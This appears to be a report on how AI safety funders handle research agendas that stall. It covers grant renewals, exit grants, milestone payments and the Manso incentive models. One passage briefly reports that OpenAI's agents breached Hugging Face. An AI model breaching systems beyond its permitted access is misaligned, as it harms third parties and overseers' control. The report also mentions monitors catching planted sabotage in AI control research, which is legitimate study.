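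Open Philanthropy seems to have made no further public grants to MIRI. Longterm Wiki's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) — Total Funding Raised* lists about $14.8 million from 2016 to 2020 and nothing later. That total matches the four grants above plus $150,000 for a project to retrain people for AI safety work, although the site marks its record as unverifiable. Coefficient Giving publishes many but not all of its grants, so a later one could be missing from the public record.

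Even if the funding did stop, the admission of failure may not have been the cause. MIRI (2025) said the support it received in 2020 and 2021 had let it go six years without a fundraiser, so it may not have asked for a renewal. Open Philanthropy might also have lost confidence in MIRI or disagreed with its new strategy. At the end of 2024, MIRI had $16 million in reserves, and MIRI (2024) told supporters that it didn't know how many funders of its alignment research would pay for policy and communications. It thought the new work might be easier to fund because the argument for it was simpler.

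MIRI sought $6 million in December 2025 but raised $3.4 million, of which $1.6 million was matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) then reported gifts of $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz is one of Coefficient Giving's two main donors, but MIRI credited the gift to him alone and did not mention Coefficient Giving.

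After MIRI abandoned its research, one of the people behind the original grants gave it more than Open Philanthropy had in any single earlier grant. That is encouraging for a group that wants to change course, but the gift came five years after MIRI admitted that its research had stalled, and after it had adopted a completely new strategy. A researcher deciding today whether to report a stall couldn't count on a similar gift.

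### Redwood Research and Ought

Redwood Research offers a clearer example of a funder continuing to support a group through a pivot. Before it became known for AI control, Redwood worked on interpretability and on adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs chosen to make it fail. Open Philanthropy gave Redwood four grants totalling $9.42 million in 2021. In August 2022 it gave $10.7 million over 18 months, and in 2023 it gave another $5.3 million. All of these grants were unrestricted general support.

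Redwood's 2023 grant was half the size of the one before and came around the time Redwood was changing direction. Open Philanthropy didn't publish its reason for the amount or the period the grant covered, so the yearly rate may have fallen by less than half, or not at all. Any loss of confidence was temporary. By September 2026, Redwood had its $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving and, as Stan reported, OpenAI had brought it in to help investigate how OpenAI's agents had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

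But AI control went well, and a funder doesn't need much patience to support a group whose new agenda is succeeding. Funding Redwood in 2023 was a harder decision, because the new agenda had produced few results. Open Philanthropy funded it that year and has not made its reasons public.

Open Philanthropy's 2020 grant to Ought is useful mainly for interpreting the MIRI grants. Ought, a nonprofit that later focused on an AI research assistant called Elicit, received $1.59 million for general support. It was then studying factored cognition, which breaks a hard question into small pieces that different people or AI systems can answer separately. Longterm Wiki's *Ought — General Support (2020)* has nearly the same sentence as the MIRI grants about seeing the pros and cons as before and leaving the amount to the committee. The sentence was evidently stock wording, so it doesn't show how closely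 anyone had looked at MIRI's research that year.

### Why did MIRI's funding keep growing?

Patience with people it valued may explain Open Philanthropy's 2016 grant to MIRI better than its later ones. In 2016 the funder was unconvinced by the research, but it wanted to keep an unusual group working on a neglected problem and believed MIRI might do something useful that nobody could predict. Patience would also explain why it kept paying after disappointing results, but not why it paid so much more each year.

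Open Philanthropy may also have deferred to reputation. One researcher's standing in machine learning carried a lot of weight in 2017, but the funder did not simply defer to MIRI's own reputation. In 2016 it published a review comparing MIRI's output to a graduate student's, and criticised the organisation for communicating in ways that put off mainstream researchers.

Weak feedback best explains the funding decisions of 2019 and 2020. Open Philanthropy admitted that it didn't understand its large grantees well enough, MIRI kept most of its work private, and the committee voted on whole organisations. Outsiders can't rule out that committee members knew more than Open Philanthropy published. But if they had known in early 2020 how close MIRI was to giving up its main project, a record two-year grant would have been an odd response, unless they meant to fund the search for a new project.

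Open Philanthropy could also have been making a deliberate long-shot bet. It describes its approach as "hits-based", accepting many failures to find a few very large successes. On that view, a small chance that MIRI was right about something everyone else had missed could justify millions of dollars, and the eventual failure wouldn't make the decision wrong. But a funder making such a bet still needs to know when to stop. Open Philanthropy set itself a rough test in 2016 and didn't revisit it in its published reasons for the last two grants.

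How to reward honesty depends on which explanation is right. If the funder was patient, grantees mainly need to know that, so that they feel safe reporting a stall. If it was poorly informed, it couldn't tell an honest grantee from a silent one, and would have needed a way to find out how the research was going before it could reward honesty.

### Renewals and changes of plan today

Open Philanthropy ended the committee in February 2022 and gave its work to specialist teams. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, the person who investigated a grant now typically contacts the grantee about every six months, by phone or with a form, to ask about progress and challenges. When a renewable grant is about to end, Coefficient Giving investigates again, focusing more on what has happened since the last grant. A renewal that isn't much larger than the previous grant can skip the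 first stage of approval.

Most grantees don't have to write formal reports. Individuals are one exception, because the law may require a short account of what they did with the money. Independent researchers, who have the most to lose from admitting that their agenda has stalled, are therefore more likely to have to report in writing.

Grantees can use the six-monthly conversations to report a problem early, but doing so could put their renewal at risk. In an older description of the same practice, Open Philanthropy said it used these calls to learn from its grants, and that what it learned was central to later funding decisions. A grantee who knows this has a reason to describe a stall as a delay. Separating learning from funding decisions would be difficult, since a grantmaker considering a renewal can't forget what the grantee told them.

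Coefficient Giving's most detailed public rules on renewal are for its farm animal welfare grants. In *The Farm Animal Welfare Grantee Experience*, the fund asks grantees seeking renewal for a budget, new goals and a list of accomplishments, with evidence of progress towards the current grant's goals. An alignment researcher with a stalled agenda would have little to list, unless one of the original goals had been to find out whether the agenda worked. The fund doesn't use legally required reports in its renewal decisions, and it often gives an exit grant when it declines to renew. It also makes a few "experimental" grants of up to $300,000, which last at most two years and can't be renewed. Their recipients have less reason to hide a failure, because no renewal depends on it. Nothing public suggests that the AI safety team follows the same rules.

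A funder's published priorities may matter more to technical researchers than its renewal procedure. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million across 21 research areas. It marked eight as favourites and set a high bar for funding three others, including new agendas for aligning superintelligent systems. In interpretability, the funder wanted researchers to look beyond sparse autoencoders, then the most widely studied tool for finding the concepts a network represents. It warned that the list leaned towards areas its evaluators knew and that its priorities would probably change.

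The call made some pivots much easier. A researcher could propose a new idea in a 300-word expression of interest and expect an answer within two weeks. Open Philanthropy welcomed people new to the field and said that many researchers had recently switched into safety and done valuable work. Someone moving into one of the favoured areas would have found funding and encouragement, whether their old agenda had stalled or they were leaving a healthy one to follow the funding. But researchers would have faced the high bar if a failed project had convinced them that the field needed a completely new approach.

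The call offered general support to existing research nonprofits, but its grants for single projects typically covered six months to two years. A nonprofit with general support could change its agenda partway through, as Redwood did. A researcher with a project grant would probably need to talk to the funder first, and there is little public guidance on how that conversation would go. The closest is Open Philanthropy's *Educational Scholarship Guidelines*, which ask graduate students to tell the funder if they leave a degree early, take time away or switch to part-time study. These are changes in a student's circumstances, and a research agenda can stall without any of them.

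Coefficient Giving doesn't appear to have a public policy on stalled agendas. Grantees have to guess from how their own grantmaker behaves and from past cases, and the two best-known cases suggest different answers. Redwood changed its agenda and kept its funding. MIRI announced that its research had failed and then received no known grant from the same funder for at least five years, possibly because it didn't ask. A cautious grantee could easily see the lack of grants as punishment. Coefficient Giving could correct that impression by explaining why the grants stopped, or by promising that an honest report of a stall won't count against a renewal. Grantees would have more reason to believe the promise after seeing Coefficient Giving keep it.

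## Long flexible grants and transition money for researchers who change direction

A funder can make such a promise easier to believe by paying in advance. A researcher with three more years of unrestricted funding can drop an agenda without worrying much about the next renewal. Transition money can do the same for someone whose grant is about to end. Some evidence suggests that such funding encourages people to try risky ideas, but none of it measures whether researchers admit failure sooner.

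### Why a funder might tolerate early failure

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models how an employer should pay a worker to try new methods when the employer can see the worker's results but not their actions. The worker makes two attempts at a task, each ending in success or failure, and on each attempt can use an established method, try a new one or slack off. The new method is less likely to succeed on the first attempt, but a success would show that it is better than the established one.

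Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the established method works half the time. The new one is equally likely to be useless or to work 80% of the time, so a first try has a 40% chance of success. A worker who uses the established method twice averages one success. A worker who tries the new method first, and goes back to the established one if that try fails, averages 1.02. The first attempt is less likely to succeed, but what the worker learns from it improves the second by more than enough to compensate.

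Suppose the employer pays a bonus for each success and dismisses anyone whose first attempt fails. The worker sticks with the established method because it earns an average of 0.75 bonuses, while the new one earns only 0.72. A short grant that the funder renews only after good results has much the same effect.

In Manso's solution, the employer pays nothing for an early success, because early success is more likely with the established method. The employer instead pays a bonus for two successes in a row, and pays enough for a success after a failure to keep the worker trying. With the numbers above, someone who tries the new method is 1.28 times as likely to succeed twice, so the bonus goes disproportionately to people who explore.

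An employer can sometimes encourage exploration more cheaply by paying for early failure. If the safe method works 80% of the time, and the new one has a 70% chance of working every time and otherwise fails, someone who explores is 1.5 times as likely to fail early but only about 1.1 times as likely to succeed twice. Early failure is therefore stronger evidence of exploration. Parts of alignment research may resemble this, because a small extension of a familiar technique nearly always produces something publishable. The employer must still reward later success, or the worker could collect the failure payment by doing nothing.

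All this depends on the worker believing that the employer will keep its word. In the model, encouraging exploration through a series of short contracts always costs more than through one long contract, and is sometimes impossible. The employer may need to promise to keep workers after a failure, even when dismissing them would by then be cheaper. Manso doesn't conclude that job security always helps, since the threat of dismissal also discourages slacking.

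In the renewal example, a researcher whose agenda has stalled has a 60% chance of renewal if they keep quiet and a 45% chance if they report it. A funder following this advice would change those chances. Suppose it renews everyone at the first review and awards a second $200,000 grant strictly on results. A researcher with a stalled agenda then has a 20% chance of winning the second grant if they stayed with the agenda and a 50% chance if they switched. A researcher with a healthy agenda has an 80% chance if they stayed and 50% if they switched, and a weak applicant has a 10% chance either way.

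| Researcher | Effect of switching at an ordinary renewal | Effect of switching with a lenient first review and a strict second |
|---|---|---|
| Has a stalled agenda | Loses $30,000 | Gains $60,000 |
| Has a healthy agenda | Loses $70,000 | Loses $60,000 |
| Is a weak applicant | Gains $50,000 | No difference |

The researcher with the stalled agenda now has a good reason to switch, even without a special reward. But the funder also gives every weak applicant a full $200,000 at the first review, so it can afford to be this lenient only if it chose applicants carefully at the start.

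Manso's model also assumes the employer can see that the first attempt failed. An alignment funder often has to learn this from the researcher, which is the main difficulty with a stalled agenda. Manso cites other economists' models in which a manager has private information about a company's prospects, and in those models severance pay can help get bad news to the board.

In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso (2013) tested the main idea in a laboratory. Participants ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds, starting with advice from a previous manager whose location was decent but not the best. Of those who earned a share of all their profits, 40% ended up in the best location, compared with 60% of those on a fixed wage and 80% of those who earned a share of profits from the last ten rounds only.

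The fixed-wage group explored a lot, but only 55% of its members kept careful records of what they had tried, compared with 82% of those whose pay depended on later results. Unrestricted grants may carry the same risk, because a long grant with no serious review at the end looks more like the fixed wage. Participants earned about $24 for an hour, though, and people with careers at stake may behave differently.

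### The Howard Hughes investigators

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American charity, funds biomedical scientists in roughly the way Manso recommends. It funds people instead of projects, usually for five years at a time, and lets them move money away from work that isn't succeeding. Its first review is fairly lenient, and a scientist it drops gets two more years of funding while looking for other support.

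In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) checked whether the institute behaves as it claims. The institute ended 15.5% of appointments at the first review and 28.3% of those remaining at the second. A scientist's publications helped predict the outcome of the second review but not the first.

Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes but still needed other grants, especially from the NIH. After removing people with no good match in the other group, they had 69 Howard Hughes investigators and 348 prize winners. They gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the investigators, and their preferred estimates compared how each group's output changed after the appointments.

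Appointment as a Howard Hughes investigator raised a scientist's output of papers by 39%, of papers among the most-cited 5% by 55%, and of papers among the top 1% by 97%. The investigators also produced about a third more flops, meaning papers that ranked lower on citations than anything the scientist had published before. The keywords on their papers overlapped about 10% less with those on their earlier work and were newer to science as a whole.

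The increase in flops would be surprising if the institute had simply picked rising stars, and it fits better with scientists taking more risks. Selection could still explain part of the result, because the judges may have spotted people who were about to branch out anyway. Universities nominate the candidates, which at least makes it harder for adventurous scientists to put themselves forward.

The investigators also had generous budgets, and they published no more papers per dollar than NIH-funded researchers. This comparison can't separate the effects of longer funding, freedom, money and detailed feedback from the institute's reviewers. An earlier draft had a second comparison group, 92 scientists with NIH awards for highly promising projects. MIT News reported that the investigators had about as many papers in the top 5% as that group, and 50% more in the top 1%. The advantage looks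 smaller when the comparison scientists also have unusually good funding.

The most awkward finding for alignment may be how long the gains took to appear. The two groups produced similar numbers of papers for about three years after the appointments, and the investigators pulled ahead only after four or five years, by which time many alignment researchers expect very powerful AI. In interviews, some investigators also said they had waited for their first renewal before branching out, even though the institute encouraged them to take risks. Azoulay told MIT News that a researcher "has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished", and some investigators evidently didn't believe this until they had been through a review.

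### How much does length matter?

A survey of American professors suggests that making grants longer would, on its own, do little to change how they work. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked professors at 150 leading research institutions how a hypothetical grant of randomly varied size and length would affect their research. Longer grants made tenured professors, but not untenured ones, more willing to pursue risky projects. Realistic changes to a grant's size or length, of about 15% to 30%, altered the chance of choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points.

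Larger grants made professors more likely to expand their existing projects, while smaller ones made them more likely to choose projects less related to their current work. Giving a very large grant to an agenda that shows early promise could therefore make it harder for researchers to leave that agenda.

The professors cared much more about a grant's size than its length. On average, they would give up about $50,000 for an extra year, and they valued a 1% increase in size nearly four times as much as a 1% increase in length. The questions were hypothetical, so the professors might choose differently with real money.

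Independent alignment researchers might answer differently, because an extra year of funding may be their only job security, while most professors keep their jobs when a grant ends. Independent researchers should therefore value longer grants more. But the finding about tenure suggests otherwise, because people whose long-term position was insecure did not take more risks when they had a longer grant. A two-year grant may be too short to make anyone feel secure.

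The Howard Hughes results and the survey can be reconciled, because the institute changed nearly everything about how a scientist got money, while Myers and Tham varied only the size and length of grants. An alignment funder that added a year to its usual project grant and kept the same renewal process should expect effects closer to the small ones in the survey.

### Unrestricted money in alignment

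Some alignment organisations already have funding that lets them change direction. Redwood Research kept its general support while it changed agendas, and MIRI had general support throughout its failed project. In March 2025 Open Philanthropy gave about $1.6 million in general support to a London research centre, according to Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI*. Open Philanthropy's call for proposals that year favoured work within listed research areas, which gave applicants less freedom.

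A proposal that has circulated among alignment researchers would give similar freedom to individuals. Established researchers could each choose perhaps five people to fund for two years or more, with few required outputs. They would judge candidates by how their thinking developed over at least a year of occasional mentoring, and use the same test to decide whether to keep funding them. Candidates wouldn't need a fixed agenda, and a good criticism of existing work would count as much as a new idea, so the grants would suit someone who had just discovered why their own agenda couldn't work.

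Mentors' time would be much scarcer than money. If 20 mentors each chose five people at $100,000 a year, the scheme would cost $10 million a year, about 1% of what Coefficient Giving expects to spend on AI safety in 2026. Azoulay and colleagues worried that expanding the Howard Hughes programme could run into the same shortage of time, because its feedback takes up a lot of elite scientists' time and might get worse if they had to review many more people.

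Sceptics reply that grantmakers have already tried something similar. The Long-Term Future Fund paid many people to learn new skills or move into alignment, and the sceptics have seen little important research come of it. They also worry that easy money now attracts more opportunists. Supporters answer that those grants offered too little time and mentoring to be a fair test. Both sides rely mostly on personal impressions.

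The proposal would also favour people who are already well known or know someone who is. A mentor can follow only a few newcomers for a year and will tend to pick people they have met. The Howard Hughes programme has the same bias, since its judges look for a major paper the candidate produced without a mentor. A funder could reduce this bias by taking open applications for the year of mentoring, but it would still reject most people on little evidence.

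A more basic objection is that a long grant removes the penalty for changing direction but doesn't reward researchers for explaining why they changed. A researcher could drop a stalled agenda in the third month, start something else and never mention it, leaving others to repeat the mistake. A less scrupulous researcher could keep working on the stalled agenda and avoid questions for two years instead of one.

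The funder could let recipients decide when to change agendas and ask for a short explanation each time. A researcher with 18 months of income left has much less to fear from writing one than a researcher whose renewal is due next month, so the funder might need to pay little or nothing for an honest account.

### Exit grants and salaries between agendas

Exit grants help people whose funding is ending anyway. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave Future of Research, a group trying to improve how science works, $300,000 over two years. The funder then focused less on science policy than it had planned and decided it could not evaluate the group properly, so it ended its support for reasons unrelated to the quality of the group's work. Its last grant, recorded in Longterm Wiki's *Future of Research*, was $150,000, which gave the group another year at the same rate while it looked for other money.

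AI safety has had at least one large exit grant. In October 2023 Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, $1,866,559 to cover approximately one year of operations, according to Good Ventures' grant description, *Center for AI Safety*. A year is a sensible length for an organisation, given how long applications to other funders can take.

The lemonade experiment gives some reason to think that exit money also affects what people do before they leave. Ederer and Manso told some participants that the game would stop after ten rounds if their early profits were too low. Even under the pay scheme that had worked best, this rule reduced the share who found the best location from 80% to 45%. The share was 65% when participants knew they would get a payout if the game stopped early. An exit grant can only have this effect if researchers know about it while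 they are still choosing what to work on, so a funder gains more by publishing the terms in advance than by offering a generous grant at the last minute.

Retraining stipends pay for time to learn. In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $150,000 to help programmers and other technical people move into AI safety. The programme gave each person a stipend, structure and guidance for three to six months. If each stipend were paid at $80,000 a year, the grant would have covered roughly four to seven people. The programme was for people entering the field. A researcher already in the field who moves from agent foundations to experiments on language models could need just as long to learn the new work, and would have more trouble finding a programme meant for them.

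Without transition money, an ordinary gap between jobs can use up a lot of research time. After MIRI closed its Agent Foundations team in mid-2024, one member, abramdemski (2024), described in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* being out of work for more than a month without new funding. The researcher had spent much of that year discussing the closure and then looking for grants and jobs. By contrast, when OpenAI disbanded a seven-person team that promoted its mission, it moved all seven to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

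A funder could offer grant-funded researchers something similar by paying their salaries between agendas. Six months at $80,000 a year is $40,000, the same as the reward that worked in the renewal example. The funder could pay it to anyone who gave good evidence that their agenda had stalled, whether or not their next proposal succeeded.

If funders tried to save money by stopping the salary as soon as the researcher found a new grant, the 45% in the renewal example who report a stall and win a renewal straight away would receive nothing. Funders would then have to offer about $55,000, or a little over eight months' pay, to make reporting the stall worthwhile. Researchers would also have a reason to put off starting their next grant. Letting them keep half of whatever was left when they found new funding would reduce the offer needed to about $39,000 and give them less reason to delay.

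### Who should pay when an agenda is overtaken?

In 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, announced that it would stop funding several areas within its larger programmes, which left some grantees looking for money. It said that it had expanded too quickly and that its leaders lacked the time and energy to engage with so many strategies. It apologised to the affected grantees and said the decision was "not reflective of the value of their work".

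The cuts amounted to less than 5% of the foundation's yearly grantmaking, but a cut that is small for a funder can be most of a grantee's income. Good Ventures hoped other donors would take over some of the work and admitted it was probably leaving valuable opportunities unfunded. It also decided not to fund research on whether digital minds could matter morally, a new area that interested Open Philanthropy's staff. By October 2025 it was willing to consider such work. A research group that closes in the meantime can't easily re-form when the funder changes its mind.

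When a funder ends an agenda because it has changed its mind, it should bear most of the cost. It knows about the decision first and can choose when to act on it. It can spread the cost over hundreds of grants, while a researcher cannot insure against a foundation's leaders getting too busy. If researchers have to carry this risk themselves, they will prefer whichever agendas the most funders like, and it will be hard to attract good people to unusual ones. A final year of funding for everything Good Ventures dropped would have cost it at most about 5% of one year's grants.

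Responsibility is less clear when an agenda is dropped because the technology has advanced. MIRI (2024) explained that Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up the Agent Foundations team, no longer expected its work to produce significant results in time, because AI was advancing so fast. MIRI considered giving the team a new focus, or letting it raise its own money as an independent group under MIRI's legal umbrella, before deciding to part ways. Nobody had shown that the research was wrong, and one MIRI employee later called the team "a slam dunk at the time" and credited it with ideas that had become basic to how the field discusses agency.

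Researchers on such a team can see the technology changing as well as their funder can, so they could reasonably share the risk. They may also disagree with their funder about what the change means. Agent Foundations researchers, for example, intended to continue independently. A funder that has lost faith in an agenda shouldn't have to support it indefinitely, but it can pay for long enough to let other funders judge the work, without settling who is right.

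A serious argument against exit grants is that the money could go to work the funder now thinks would help the world more. Grantees also knew that their grants would end. These are good reasons to keep exit grants short, but if a funder leaves abruptly, researchers may later avoid specialised agendas that only it supports. This risk is greatest for Coefficient Giving, because it provides so much of the field's money that few other funders could replace it.

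A funder can sometimes avoid much of the disruption by finding a successor before it leaves. When Open Philanthropy closed its programme for university groups, it passed responsibility for funding most of the AI safety groups to Kairos, a field-building organisation. Finding a successor is easier for a programme of small, similar grants than for a research agenda that only a few people understand.

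Exit money is fairly hard to abuse when the funder starts the process, since the recipient doesn't have to claim anything. It is easier to abuse when researchers can request it themselves, because someone whose project simply went badly could blame the technology. The funder should ask what public event undermined the agenda and check it against the reason for the work in the original proposal. A researcher who can't name one may still have honestly stalled, but that claim needs the closer checking described earlier. The funder could also limit each person to one such payment every few years and require at least a year of serious work first. Six months' pay for an individual and a year's costs for an organisation would usually give them long enough to find other support, without making it attractive to move from one abandoned agenda to the next.

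## Payments tied to milestones

A long unrestricted grant makes it safer for a researcher to leave a stalled agenda, but the funder may not hear about the stall until the money runs out. The funder can ask about progress earlier if it splits the grant into a base payment, which the researcher receives whatever happens, and a conditional payment for meeting a milestone by an agreed date. Whether this encourages honesty depends mostly on what counts as meeting the milestone.

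With a result milestone, the funder pays if the research succeeds, for example by showing that a method for detecting deception works on a larger model. A researcher who runs the test properly and finds that the method fails loses the payment, even though the finding is useful. With a decision milestone, the funder pays for a documented decision to continue, change or stop, along with the evidence for it. The same researcher could then be paid for reporting the failed test and explaining what to do next.

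A funder could also pay for completing the test, whatever it shows. This doesn't punish a negative finding, but a researcher who realises in month four that the test is pointless still has to run it to get paid.

### A $300,000 grant

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a funder awards $300,000 for 18 months of work. It guarantees $200,000 for the first year and will pay the other $100,000 at month 12 if the researcher meets a milestone. In month 6, the researcher realises the agenda has stalled.

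If a $100,000 milestone payment depends on a result, a researcher who reports that the work has stalled gives up the money. If the researcher says nothing and spends six months looking for a flattering way to present the method, they might have a 30% chance of persuading the funder that it works. Saying nothing is then worth $30,000 to the researcher on average, and the funder gets six months of wasted work.

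Under a decision milestone, the researcher can report the stall and still receive the $100,000. But if the funder pays for any document that arrives on time, a researcher who hides the stall and decides to "continue" gets the same amount, so there is no financial reward for honesty. To reward it, the funder needs a reviewer to check the evidence. Suppose the reviewer accepts 90% of honest reports of a stall, but only 50% of decisions to continue that hide one.

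| Researcher's choice | Result milestone | Decision milestone, unchecked | Decision milestone, checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report the stall and change direction | $200,000 | $300,000 | $290,000 |
| Hide the stall and continue | $230,000 | $300,000 | $250,000 |

The researcher also has to think about the next grant. In the renewal example, reporting a stall cost $30,000 on average. A result milestone doubles that loss to $60,000, while the checked decision milestone turns it into a gain of $10,000. If the reviewer accepts 90% of honest reports, the researcher gains from reporting a stall only if the reviewer also rejects more than 40% of decisions to continue that aren't justified.

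Researchers with healthy agendas have little reason to fake a stall, because they can earn the same $100,000 by continuing. The funder still has to pay people who decide to stop. If it withholds payment because there is no more work to fund, researchers who ought to stop will propose a change of direction instead. It could pay those who stop their salary for the last six months and keep the money meant for research costs.

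The grantmaker who already knows the project is the cheapest judge, but often also decides on the renewal. Researchers would be less afraid to report to an outside reviewer, especially if the funder paid the reviewer the same fee whatever the verdict. The review also has to finish before month twelve, or a researcher without savings will have to look for other work while waiting.

### What happens when a project misses a milestone

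The best data on conditional research funding come from ARPA-E, a US government agency that funds risky energy technology. *Know when to fold ‘em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) used the agency's internal records to study how staff managed projects after funding them. Staff could end a project, or shrink or extend its budget and timetable.

The National Academies' *ARPA-E's Internal Operations* (2017) gives more detailed figures, based on an earlier working paper by Goldstein and Kearney, who analysed the outcomes of 234 projects that had finished by the end of 2015. The average award was $2.3 million. Each quarter, a programme director met the team and rated the project green if it was on track, yellow if it had missed milestones but could recover, and red if it had missed major ones and might not recover. Directors gave green ratings in 55% of quarters, yellow in 38% and red in 7%.

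At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or removed. The true share is probably higher, because the agency's database didn't reliably record changes to a milestone's target or date. On average, projects gained half a year and $0.2 million. The agency ended 25 projects early, between 6% and 11% of the total. The range is wide because the National Academies chapter gives the number of completed projects as 440 in one place and 234 in another.

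When a team missed a milestone, the director usually talked with them to find out what they had learned and why they had fallen short, and could then lower the target, move the date or drop the milestone. About a third of projects with a red rating improved by the next quarter. But nearly all the projects the agency ended early had a red rating at the time.

Goldstein and Kearney found that staff responded more strongly to poor performance than to good. They also found that projects whose budget or timetable staff had cut were less likely to produce short-term research outputs than projects that ended up a similar size without a cut. Staff may have correctly identified the weaker projects, or the cuts may have disrupted work that would have gone well. Without similar projects that staff left alone, it is hard to know how much active management helped.

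ARPA-E's flexibility offers alignment researchers only some reassurance, because the programme director, not the researcher, had the power to change the project. A team with bad news therefore had to report it to the person who could recommend ending its funding. These figures don't show whether teams reported problems sooner than they would have under an ordinary grant.

Progress is also much easier to measure at ARPA-E. One programme funded new ways of storing electricity only if the projected cost was $100 per kilowatt-hour. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2018), in *Funding Breakthrough Research*, argue that this way of managing research needs goals and sub-goals that staff can measure. They think it suits basic research badly, and say that the goal of one US programme, to "revolutionize" understanding of the human brain, may be too hard to track. All four had worked on the National Academies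 review, so their assessment of the agency isn't independent.

Alignment theory has the same difficulty as brain research. A group trying to define what it would mean for an AI system to be honest can't report that it is 40% of the way there. A computer can check the group's proofs, but that can't establish whether the theorems would matter for a real system. Experiments are easier to score. AI control researchers can measure how often a monitor catches planted sabotage, although a good score on today's models may not hold for later ones. ARPA-E is therefore a better guide to managing these experiments than to managing agent foundations research.

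### Conditions on growth

Coefficient Giving's 2026 grant to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation formerly called Sequent, has a base of $108 million. Another $52 million, about a third of the total, depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power Resolution needs. Resolution aims to make faster progress towards "higher-confidence alignment", or to find evidence of why alignment is hard.

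These conditions concern growth rather than findings, so Resolution can report that a line of research has failed without missing a milestone. Such a report would serve one of Resolution's stated aims. Conditions on hiring are also quicker to write than conditions on research, which may have mattered because the grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation.

Growth conditions could still discourage a group from abandoning its agenda. If Resolution concluded in its first year that its approach was hopeless, it would probably hire fewer people and use less computing power, and so receive less of the $52 million. Coefficient Giving has good reason not to pay for unneeded computing power. A group that has hired quickly for one agenda may also find it harder to move to another, because its new staff have skills suited to the old one.

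The next round of fundraising may put more pressure on Resolution than these conditions do. Coefficient Giving is its only initial funder, and Resolution hopes to raise larger sums from several sources "once we demonstrate success". Its researchers could then face the usual choice between reporting that their work has stalled and sounding hopeful, with far more money at stake.

### The Alignment Project's terms

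The Alignment Project, a fund led by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), places much tighter conditions on researchers. Its standard agreement covers projects funded by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and the fund's other backers may use different terms.

DSIT's template divides a grant into monthly instalments, each with its own deliverables, and provides for monthly reviews. Recipients must immediately report anything that threatens the planned work, but they "may not make any changes" to that work themselves. DSIT can change the work by giving reasonable written notice. A recipient who wants to change direction needs an agreement signed by both sides.

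If DSIT considers progress unsatisfactory, it can suspend payments, end the grant or demand back some or all of the money it has paid. It must first give the recipient a chance to fix any problem it considers fixable. A stalled agenda may not be fixable, so a researcher who honestly reports a stall could in principle have to repay money already spent on salaries.

UK AISI's guidance for applicants, *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), was somewhat gentler. If a team couldn't complete its project, a formal review would follow, and the funders might then stop paying or ask for a partial refund "unless valid reasons are provided". A carefully documented negative result ought to be a valid reason, and the funders could relieve much of applicants' worry by saying so.

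Under the agreement, a team can meet its milestone even if the result is negative. Acceptable deliverables include papers, code and experiments, so an applicant can promise to run an experiment without promising that it will work. Changing direction after a negative result is harder. UK AISI recommended that projects it funds directly last only four to six months, and it excluded training costs because it expected teams to have the necessary skills already. A researcher who needed three months to learn a new area would have trouble fitting that into such a grant.

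Payment normally comes after the recipient has covered the month's costs. A university can manage this more easily than a small nonprofit. In another of its grant programmes, UK AISI replaced payment on completion with monthly payments to help smaller organisations with cash flow. For the Alignment Project, it was willing to consider one advance payment in exceptional cases.

Some of this strictness may come from the need to account for public money, which private funders can avoid. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation that also backs the Alignment Project, prefers to give universities and other institutions gifts instead of formal grants. *The Science of Trustworthy AI Research Agenda* (2026) explains that Schmidt Sciences can adapt the terms of a gift quickly when circumstances change, and that gifts generally involve less reporting. Gifts therefore make a change of agenda easier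 to arrange, but they give the funder fewer chances to notice stalled work.

### When ARIA changed its own plans

Funders sometimes need decision milestones too. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), another British government funder, runs a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, which develops mathematical ways to verify that AI systems and the software they write are safe. ARIA originally planned to give £18 million to one organisation to develop the machine learning this would need. It first paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* (2025) then invited applications by 1 October, including from teams that hadn't been paid to write proposals.

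ARIA called off the competition shortly before the deadline. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that leading AI models had improved faster than expected. He now thought many of the capabilities ARIA wanted to pay for would soon exist anyway.

Dalrymple already thought ARIA would more likely than not choose no winner, but hadn't realised it could cancel so late. Then a colleague asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" ARIA's leaders quickly agreed. If there had been a fixed date for deciding whether to continue, change or stop, someone might have asked that question earlier and saved applicants some work.

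Ammann, Dalrymple's successor, writes in the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), that the £18 million went to the programme's tool-building work. ARIA also dropped a planned second round of funding for applications in physical systems and turned towards cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page, existing application projects would continue to their scheduled end, and a few teams with "exceptional progress" might get extensions. ARIA did not change the tool-building teams' contracts, funding or objectives when the programme changed director.

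ARIA let existing projects finish and cancelled only funding it had not yet awarded. That is a reasonable minimum when a funder decides that an agenda has been overtaken. In its public explanations, ARIA doesn't mention any further payment to the teams that had prepared for the cancelled £18 million competition. It also tied possible extensions to results, so a team that had convincingly shown why its approach wouldn't work might have struggled to qualify.

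### Gaming, exploration and short horizons

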